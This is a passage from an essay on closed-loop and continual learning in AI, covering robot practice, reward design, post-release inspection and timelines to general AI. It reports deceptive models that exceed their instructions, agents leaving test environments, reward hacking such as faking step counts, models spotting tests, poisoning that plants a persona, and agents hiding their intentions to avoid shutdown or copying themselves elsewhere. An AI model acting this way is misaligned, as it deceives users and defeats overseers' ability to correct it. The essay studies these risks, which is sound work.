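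Using more robots finishes the trials sooner but doesn't reduce the human work. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each attempt and reset the scene, a million trials take more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work. Extra machines also can't speed up experiments that depend on one another. If cells need a week to grow and each experiment depends on the previous result, 50 rounds take almost a year.

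One way to reduce robot time is to need fewer trials. The box-assembly robots made 1,920 attempts of at most ten minutes each, or no more than 320 hours in total. This was enough because pretraining and demonstrations had already made their first attempts sensible. A robot that plugs in a phone 16% of the time gets a success to learn from about once in six attempts. If it succeeded once in 10,000 one-minute attempts, each success would take about a week.

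### Practice in simulation

The other way is to practise in a simulator, which can run faster than real time, reset itself and score every attempt. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder thinks the main remaining research problem is building simulators from real recordings and then transferring what robots learn in them to the real world.

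The transfer is difficult because small errors in a simulator can ruin a precise movement. A box that leaves a robot's hand at speed v slides a distance of

v² / (2 μ g)

where μ measures friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half a metre per second, the box slides 2.5 centimetres if μ is 0.5, and 4.2 centimetres if it is 0.3. A robot that had practised only with the first value would miss by 1.7 centimetres on the slipperier table, which is enough to knock a cup off the edge.

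Engineers often deal with this by varying the simulator. If friction ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 during practice, no single push works every time, and the robot does better if it watches how far the box slides and adjusts the next push. The real friction then only has to fall within that range. This works well for walking, where the physics is fairly simple, but cloth, liquids and sticky cardboard, which the π∗0.6 robots had to handle, are much harder to simulate. Varying the simulator also doesn't help with a factor the engineers left out, such as a drawer that sticks in damp weather. Javed's objection to simulators applies here, since people have to notice the difference between the simulator and the real world and correct it.

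A system could also learn its own simulator. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 built a world model from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then improved by practising inside that model. 蒋 reports that it could work out how to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a randomly generated world. But a learned simulator has errors wherever it has few recordings to learn from, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. For example, if a world model wrongly predicts that a cup released in mid-air will stay up, training may teach a robot to let go early, and only real trials would reveal the mistake.

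### Breadth, duration and the choice of tasks

No single system yet learns across many fields, keeps improving for a long time and chooses its own tasks. Absolute Zero comes closest to choosing its own tasks, but they are all short Python puzzles, and the researchers decided what kinds of puzzle it could set. The robots practise whatever people give them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets customers upload data and adapt the company's models to each application themselves. Le Fil Robotique's *Trouve ce que tu ne sais pas faire* (2026) describes FIND, a method for automating the choice of what to practise. It directs a robot's real-world practice towards what the robot can't yet do, but it still aims to improve a model that people have already trained.

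The broadest robot models get most of their breadth from pretraining. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents Physical Intelligence's newer model as a generalist. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although it had learned to fold only on much smaller ones. It had used the industrial arms for other tasks and could combine the two kinds of experience. Practice then makes such a model faster and more reliable at a particular job.

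Outside games, the best results so far come from building on GPT-style training. The models that set their own coding problems, the theorem provers and π∗0.6 all started from networks trained on human text. AlphaZero shows that this isn't always necessary, but chess is unusually easy to start learning from scratch. Two players who move at random will still finish their games, and one of them will sometimes win, so an untrained network has wins and losses to learn from straight away. A robot that moved its arms at random would almost never make an espresso, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

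V-JEPA 2 and AdaJEPA come closest to replacing GPT-style methods, since neither learns by predicting text. They need far less robot data than the other approaches, and LeCun's approach could overtake those if this advantage carries over to harder tasks. So far, the evidence for it comes only from tasks with cups, boxes and simulated objects.

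## Whether serious danger waits for closed-loop learning

Some people find it reassuring that closed-loop learners are still so limited. Their argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Present methods cannot produce general intelligence.
2. Only a generally intelligent system that directs itself could cause a catastrophe.
3. AI therefore cannot cause a catastrophe until someone builds a different kind of system, such as a closed-loop learner.
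4. The danger is therefore not yet pressing.

Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a talk in which Sutton played down worries about threatening AIs, partly because "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton reason about future agents' algorithms to predict what those agents will be able to do, and that they could predict what the agents will want in the same way.

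The claim about present methods has become much harder to defend since the proofs of 2026. Even if it is true, the danger could still be close, because GPT-style models might help people build the kind of system that the models can't become. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that only general, self-directed systems are dangerous.

### Harm without general intelligence or goals

Whether that claim is true depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who helped invent human-feedback training at OpenAI, worries most about an AI takeover. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines this as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, while a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. A takeover would require a wide range of abilities, though perhaps not physical experience. Christiano told Patel, in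 *Paul Christiano* (2026), that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control.

Other disasters need much less ability. Worley's essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* mentions the nuclear "dead hand", a device that launches missiles without a human decision. A dead hand with a faulty sensor could kill millions of people, although it would be no more intelligent than a thermostat.

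Cyberattacks require more skill than that, but it can be narrow. By August 2026 OpenAI's models had reached the level of hacking ability that the company calls "critical", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Nor does an attacker need a reliable agent. Suppose an agent can get into only one computer network in 1,000. No firm would employ it, but if someone used it against 5,000 networks and its chances were independent, it would get into at least one of them with a probability of

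1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

Accumulated errors and odd mistakes are therefore a bigger obstacle to replacing employees than to helping criminals. Mass persuasion can also work even if most attempts fail. A model that changes the mind of one reader in 200 would rarely sway a jury, but if it wrote to 2 million voters, it would change 10,000 votes.

These systems don't have to set their own goals to be dangerous either, because a person can give them a harmful one. Agents with fixed weights can already pursue such a goal for hours.

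### What present models have already done

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was highly deceptive and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it was worse than the previous model at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting its own actions. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but the case shows that a newer model can behave worse than its predecessor.

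OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments and reaching outside systems. eWeek reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards.

Christiano offered an explanation for such behaviour in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is not quite the same as helping people, and he warned that models are learning to game the grading. His example, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, was a Claude agent that, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, deceived a person who stood in the way of its task. He sees a high risk of a takeover within three years. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that he also said models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour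 to suit the evaluator. If so, good results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

The companies' own risk estimates are still low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own, against people's intentions. In August 2026 Anthropic rated a similar risk one step higher, as "low". METR reviewed that rating in October and agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

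METR accepts a version of the reassuring argument, since it relies on what the models can't do. But its version covers only the models that Anthropic had in July 2026. Someone has to check it again for each new model, and METR's time horizons suggest that abilities are growing quickly.

Byrnes gives a better reason to expect closed-loop learners to be more dangerous than present models. In pretraining, a model learns to write what people tend to write, so it picks up kindness and respect for norms along with grammar. An agent that learns from rewards doesn't pick up kindness and norms in the same way. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and it will queue only if it wants some and can't get it more easily. Most people also have an innate wish to fit in, but nobody yet knows how to write that into a reward.

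Byrnes therefore thinks that people can mostly take a language model's kindness at face value. But in 2025 he also saw callous behaviour increasing as companies used more reinforcement learning. If he is right about the cause, the danger grows with the share of training that comes from rewards, even without a new kind of system. In a comment under the post, he called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a minor problem that companies would probably fix very soon without new ideas. Judging by GPT-6.1 Astra, the problem seems harder to fix than he expected.

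### Behaviour that changes after testing

When a model's weights are fixed, people use the same model that testers examined. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many methods for testing models and making them behave as intended assume a single model that doesn't change. Learning during use would break that assumption, and it could do damage even without malicious intent. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, with nothing separating them. A model that learned a company's sales methods could lose some of its caution, much as the decorating network got worse at its old estimates while learning about new jobs.

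Small daily changes would be hard to detect. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 0.1% of dangerous requests at release, and each daily update raises that rate by 3%. The next day the rate is 0.103%, and testers would need to try about 9 million requests on each version to be reasonably sure of the difference. After 180 days the rate is about 20%. Comparing each version with the previous day's would miss the trend, but comparing it with the original would reveal the trend within weeks, because after 30 days 10,000 test requests would produce about 24 failures instead of 10.

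The meaning of a rule could also shift. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that safety training relies on the model's current concepts, such as what counts as deception or harm. If those concepts change, a model might stop refusing a request because it has learned to see it differently.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) compares learning during use to another stage of training, whose objective is to do well at whatever job the model has. Some jobs reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulation. The post cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

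Testing such a system before release would also be harder. After six months of work, its behaviour might depend on a long chain of events, each caused by earlier ones, and testers can't easily invent a realistic history of that length. According to the post, the risk is much greater if updates are unreadable and can take a model arbitrarily far from the version testers saw. Saved notes are safer in this respect because people or other models can read and delete them.

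Developers may be able to prevent some of the damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the training examples that would change the weights most also harmed safety most and pulled models back towards their pretrained behaviour. Leaving those examples out preserved much more of the safety training, and the models still performed competitively on their new tasks. But the excluded examples may sometimes be the ones a worker most needs to learn from.

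Learning during use could even improve safety. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could correct a failure soon after it happens, and that a model with a good memory of its actions could explain them better, as long as it is honest.

### Corrupted experience

Users can change a model that learns from them. In his August essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks how a developer could stop users from planting a hidden instruction or a malicious tendency in a model that pools what it learns from everyone. He compares the problem to raising children, who go out into the world and sometimes fall for crazy ideologies.

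Filtering out harmful material would help only if the harm were visible in each item. The researcher Owain Evans told Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast about a model trained on harmless-looking personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a favourite soup or composer. After training, the model began to identify as him. The data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. An attacker could feed such details to a learning model one at a time over many sessions, which would be harder to detect than supplying them all at once.

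Honest mistakes could also become permanent. A commenter under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* describes a chatbot that researches facts and then trains on its own findings, leaving out any text that contradicts them. If it accepted a false claim, it would discard the evidence that could correct it. If many copies share a memory, one copy's mistake can spread to all of them. This already happens on a small scale when several agents work from the same file of notes.

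### Byrnes against the Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton accept that agents with long-term goals would by default give people fewer chances to intervene, and that a system which thinks less like a person may be harder to understand. They also suggest three safeguards:

- An agent could notice that it was causing concern or distress and change its behaviour.
- Users' feedback could correct a bad reward step by step. A system that maximised paperclips would then get a different reward before it had used up the Earth's resources.
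- Physical experience takes time. A new drug still needs trials on people, which might limit how fast an AI could improve itself.

They add that these safeguards do not guarantee that a system's goals will match people's.

Byrnes thinks the plan would produce an agent that cooperates only while doing so benefits it. For example, the fitness assistant's reward averaged two fractions, daily steps out of 10,000 and hours of sleep out of 8, and a good week scored about 0.9. Byrnes points out that an agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter then showed 60,000 steps a day, the reward with 8 hours of sleep would be 3.5. Setting the coefficient for steps to zero would stop this, but the reward would then depend entirely on sleep, and the agent could score highly by drugging the user. A reward for the user's satisfaction would give the agent a reason to force or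 manipulate the user into expressing satisfaction.

Silver and Sutton's second network is meant to choose better combinations of signals as users react. Byrnes calls the choice among combinations of 100 signals "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and replies that the network doesn't help if every available combination can be satisfied in some dangerous way.

Byrnes agrees that, for a while, people will be able to notice a paint shaker and fix the reward, as Cursor's engineers did when Composer misbehaved. He expects this to fail once agents are good enough at planning to treat the repair as an obstacle and plan around it, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent would hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off. Earlier failures might provide a warning, but he fears that developers would train away the visible signs and think they had solved the problem.

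Even a perfect reward might not be enough to control an agent, because the agent chooses plans by its estimate of future reward. Training corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted, which may be too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its reward. People can also act against their built-in rewards, for example by avoiding an addictive drug that would feel good or, if they are already addicted, by taking medicine that blocks the pleasure. This is usually wise for the person, but similar behavior in an agent would be a problem for a developer who relied on the reward to control it.

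Byrnes's examples show how easily simple rewards go wrong, but they don't prove that every reward does. He thinks a good one probably exists, since people can be both very capable and kind, but says nobody has found it. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. His criticism applies most directly to OaK, which would learn everything from experience. A learner that started from a language model might keep some of the human tendencies it got from pretraining, depending on how much later learning overwrote them.

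Learning from physical experience is slow, which is a safeguard in work that requires running drug trials or growing crops. That slowness offers little protection in mathematics and software, where models are already strongest.

### LeCun's built-in objectives

LeCun argues that his design would be safer than a language model. A language model has only the tendencies that training gave it, and an unusual prompt may bypass them. In his system, built-in cost functions would constrain every plan. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that engineering could limit the risk of losing control.

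An explicit guardrail is an advantage. If the delivery robot has a large penalty for force above 50 newtons, it will reject a plan to ram a door before carrying it out, even if no such plan came up in training. But the guardrail applies only to what the world model predicts. If the model doesn't predict that a child is behind the door, a penalty for hitting children won't stop the robot from pushing the door open.

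Even if the costs are fixed, the configurator still sets how much weight each one gets. Suppose ramming the door has a force cost of 3 and takes one step, working the lever takes four steps, and each step of delay adds 0.1. With a weight of 1 on force, ramming has a total cost of 3.1 and the lever 0.4, so the robot uses the lever. If the configurator has learned to lower that weight to 0.05 for urgent deliveries, the total for ramming falls to 0.25 and the robot rams the door. Engineers could prevent this by setting a minimum weight, but only if they anticipated the problem.

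A guardrail against deception would also be much harder to write than one that limits force. Byrnes wrote a separate criticism of LeCun's 2022 design, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he doubts that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems would help much with learners of this kind. LeCun's guardrails would make some accidents less likely, but they are not yet a solution for a system that plans better than its designers.

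### Worley's moratorium

Worley proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems without a person in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. The purpose is to keep people able to judge each improvement, as OpenAI did in its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. This argument doesn't depend on the system having any particular reward.

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley guesses that the moratorium would make people "perhaps" 20% safer, but doesn't derive the figure. If that means a fifth less risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%. That reduction would be well worth having, but most of the danger would remain, and Worley presents the moratorium as one measure among others.

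Worley raises three objections to the proposal, besides the difficulty of saying where a loop begins and ends. A model with fixed weights can look open-loop and still change its behaviour through saved notes. A closed-loop system could pass as an open-loop one until it was too capable to control. People will also keep improving open-loop systems, which could become dangerous even with a person in the loop throughout. The last objection is the most serious, because the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra came from a training process that people designed and supervised.

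Read literally, the moratorium would also stop most of the later training behind today's leading models, because that training uses one AI to train another. The reward model used to train InstructGPT was itself an AI, and other models helped supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra. One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gains safety by crippling what AI can do. Worley answered that most AI safety policy proposals do the same, and that a government might still choose a small gain in safety. Another commenter pointed out that self-driving cars and even advanced ovens are closed-loop systems too, and said that any rule should take account of how engineers already control them.

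A person in the loop also helps only if they can tell a good update from a bad one. Composer's cycle takes about five hours, so someone approving every update would have to decide four or five times a day and would probably follow the automatic tests. A narrower rule might work better, such as letting a model learn from its own attempts but requiring a person to compare it with the last approved version before it gets wider access or starts training a successor.

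Proposals from 2026 more often make a halt depend on a model's abilities or a company's security. OpenAI says it will seek compatible international approaches to deciding when and how to slow or stop development. Christiano told Patel that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft. Such rules would also cover a dangerous model that didn't learn after release, which Worley's moratorium might miss.

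### Inspection after release

Patel objects to rules that assume a clear moment between the end of training and release. If a model changes every day, the results of a test on release day soon go out of date. He suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead, and thinks it would be a mistake to lock in safety rules now, before anyone knows what the technology will look like.

The frequency of inspections matters. In the example of a failure rate that grows by 3% a day, inspectors would find the model helping with 0.24% of dangerous requests after 30 days and 1.4% after 90 days. Annual inspections would come far too late. But a model that can recognise a test before release might also recognise an inspection, so inspectors would also need records of its ordinary work. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts more emphasis on monitoring models during use, limiting what they may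 change in themselves, and studying failures.

The EU AI Act continues to apply after a model is released. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and reduce serious risks from their use, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for monitoring after release and, for a company's most capable models, an updated report at least every six months in most cases. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models with systemic risk itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

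The Act even has provisions for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, that keep learning after release. Their developers must guard against biased outputs that feed back into later inputs. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer specified in advance don't count as substantial. This exemption suits a system that learns within narrow limits, but a developer could hardly specify in advance everything a general office assistant might learn.

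California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar difficulty because it requires a new report for a new or "substantially modified" model. None of the 180 small updates in the example would look substantial by itself. Regulators could solve this by measuring the total change since the last full assessment. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit both the California law and the EU code.

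These laws already combine duties before and after release, which partly addresses Patel's argument. His prediction doesn't justify dropping pre-release tests, because nearly all models still have fixed weights and a developer can stop a bad model most easily before anyone depends on it. Inspections would be a useful addition now and would become essential if models began to learn from their users.

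Learning during use would also give companies a reason to shorten those tests. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June. If models learned mainly from their users, a delay like that would give competitors a four-month lead in experience.

Rules tied to release can also miss what happens inside a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The EU Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. California's law comes closer to Patel's idea because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the companies write these summaries themselves, so they don't replace an outside inspection.

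## How the distinction changes estimates of when danger arrives

The time governments and companies have to set up such inspections depends on how general AI comes about. AI can already cause harms that require only narrow skills. The question here is when a more extreme danger might arrive, from AI that is at least as good as human experts in every field and that people may be unable to control.

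AI could reach general intelligence by three main routes. On the direct route, ordinary improvements to present methods are enough. On the research route, GPT-style models fall short, but they automate the AI research that finds what is missing. On the slow route, progress depends on long experience of the real world, which nobody can speed up.

On the direct route, everyone can see the danger approaching, because each public model is a little closer to it than the last. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years. On the research route, the most important signs would appear inside a few companies, and outsiders might learn of them months later or not at all. The slow route gives the most warning, probably many years, because AI would have to spread through hospitals, factories and sales offices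 in public view.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel used to dismiss the research route. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observed that companies were paying to build skills such as web browsing and Excel into their models one at a time, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn on the job. Some people expected an automated researcher to work out how to give models that ability. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

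He reversed this view on 13 November 2026. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. His argument has five steps:

1. AI is already speeding up AI research. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest-using tenth went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February.
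2. In mathematics, models went from unreliable four-digit addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. They did it without the ability to ask deep new questions, which Toby Ord considers the larger part of mathematics.
3. AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does. A company mainly wants to know which training recipe works better, and can find out by experiment without any new theory.
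4. Many advances in AI combine ideas that already exist, which models do well. Several researchers had identified the usefulness of attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, before the transformer appeared in 2017. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.
5. Automated research would therefore fit many years of progress into one, and better learning methods would improve AI in every field.

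The proofs of 2026 are a good reason for Patel to drop his earlier objection, because they show that a model that can't learn on the job can still find what people couldn't. The fourth step is less secure. Researchers in 2015 could have combined their ideas in thousands of ways and had no way of knowing which to scale up, even though the transformer looks like an obvious combination now. Models can easily propose combinations, but someone still has to pay for the computing power to test them.

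### Readers' objections

On 24 November, Patel and his general manager, Max Farrens, answered objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who uses AI at work all day, had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agrees about today's models, which he says are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. However, GPT-6 does basically everything better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to produce another improvement of that size within a year.

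Cindy Wu raised the harder problem of measuring progress. To improve AI automatically, a company needs a measure that a model can't game, and Wu thinks most of the work is defining such measures and building the data and practice tasks to go with them. Patel replied that good measures exist. In pretraining, researchers can measure a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. They could also measure how fast a system masters a new video game, or test whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

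ARC-AGI-3 supports Wu here, since GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on it did not make the model good enough for Epoch AI's own work.

Patel described a study he had commissioned with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. An automated researcher could presumably do both too.

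This is a good answer for pretraining, but the later stages of training use different data. Patel's December 2025 essay quoted Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars companies had spent paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked examples. An AI researcher running in a data centre can't write a surgeon's examples unless it already knows what a surgeon knows.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

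The best evidence for the first of Patel's steps comes from inside Anthropic, where a small METR team spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

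Researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to produce that result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on two factors:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose each factor used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithmic efficiency must contribute three. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

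rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate with the same experiment compute therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

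The result depends heavily on the figure of two. METR estimated a rate of 1.9 from an index of benchmark scores, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. With 1.4 in the same calculation, algorithmic progress would be 1.8 times as fast and labour would need to be only about three times as productive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

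Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gave a different account of the company's own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

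But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The situation may have changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about faster releases, which can happen without faster growth in capability. The October account deserves more weight for that period because it includes measurements. Companies may also differ, which would fit METR's lower estimate across all developers.

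Even a real doubling of research speed today might not lead to an explosion. Suppose a certain amount of progress takes 12 months, and each such amount produces AI that doubles the speed of research. If each amount is 1.2 times as hard as the last, the next three take 7.2, 4.3 and 2.6 months. If each is 2.5 times as hard, they take 15, 19 and 23 months, so progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

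### Whether experience can be hurried

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research would soon run out of things to learn from. Reed's reasoning is that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. The internet contains actual programming work, but mainly descriptions and advice when it comes to negotiating or raising money. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

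He thinks more efficient learning wouldn't help, because even a perfect learner can't learn from data that don't exist. Simulation wouldn't help either, because some of the facts it would need don't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until it goes on sale, perhaps not even the customers. AI would therefore have to spread through the economy before it could master the economy's work.

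The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed expects that an isolated AI improving itself against tests would mainly get better at the tests. He notes that on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

One reply is that a better learner could be deployed with little knowledge and learn each job quickly. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such a learner without varied real problems to test it on. The models' success on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against his view, though its games are far more predictable than office work.

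Copies can also gain experience in parallel. If 100,000 copies of a model each worked one eight-hour day and pooled what they learned, they would have 400 working years of experience. That would cover many routine situations, but it would not help much with business strategies that take months to test and build on one another, just as extra machines can't speed up a series of experiments that each depend on the previous result. So Reed's argument is strongest for jobs such as running a company, and weaker for jobs where results come quickly.

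It is also stronger as a forecast about jobs than about danger. Reed compares an AI escaping from a data centre to his experience of playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game in which his careful plans collapse almost at once. But an AI that had copied itself to many computers could survive plenty of failed plans, and it could practise hacking, which might matter most to its survival, without needing any customers.

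In the October essay *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts much of the predicted acceleration in AI research but doesn't expect it to lead to general superintelligence. He predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computer clusters within a few years. Agents can improve speed and cost because both are easy to measure. He thinks AI may automate pretraining research for the present class of models within two to three years. This would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, automation will make GPT-style models cheaper and better without uncovering what they lack. This conflicts directly with Patel's fifth step. We can't settle the disagreement with METR's figures, because an index of well-specified tasks would rise whether or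 not Lambert is right.

Tim Dettmers, known for methods of running large models on modest hardware, bases his doubts about AGI on physics. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence as a pure idea and forget that "computation is physical". Moving data between memory and processor takes time and energy, and he argues that graphics processors have few large improvements left and that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. If each equal gain took ten times the computing power of the one before, the third gain from now would take 1,000 times as much as the latest one, and no company could keep paying for that.

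This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on scale alone. Physical limits restrict how many calculations a machine can do, but we can infer much less from them about how much intelligence it can get from those calculations. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is clearly possible on far less power than a data centre uses. A limit on hardware would delay the research route only if there were no much more efficient method left to find.

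### A sudden advance with little computing power

Steven Byrnes thinks that such a method exists and that discovering it would be extremely dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he also thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He guesses that a machine with an equally good algorithm could learn from scratch to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

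A commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10^23 calculations, perhaps what a human brain does in a lifetime, would cost about $200,000 in 2025. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. At the commenter's price, a thousandth of GPT-4's training would have cost about $13,000, which tens of thousands of people and small groups could afford.

Byrnes estimates that turning a seemingly irrelevant method into superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and between zero and two years. He argues that GPT-style models become useful early by imitating people, while a learner that starts from nothing would look unimpressive until it had done nearly all the hard work. AlphaZero, similarly, had to work its way up to the level of a skilled player and then needed little further research to pass it. There would be no long period in which a weaker version was widely used and people could learn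 from its mistakes.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that a weaker version would come first, and that developers would run it on huge clusters before anyone made it efficient. They would probably also combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also points out that chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill, and that AlphaZero probably needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. Greenblatt's account seems more likely, because companies that already own the clusters would have good reason to try a promising method on them, but it adds only about a year of warning.

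Another commenter found Byrnes's scepticism reassuring, and asked why anyone should expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years if language models stall, given how long neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm. Byrnes replied only that nobody knows. In 2025 he said it would "probably" take 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes also predicted that language models would help with the search only as ordinary tools do, like a search engine or a software library. That prediction now looks wrong. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, and Claude has since helped to prove it. If a simple learning algorithm exists, GPT-style models might well find it, and the research route could then end in the sudden advance that Byrnes fears.

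### What forecasters were asked

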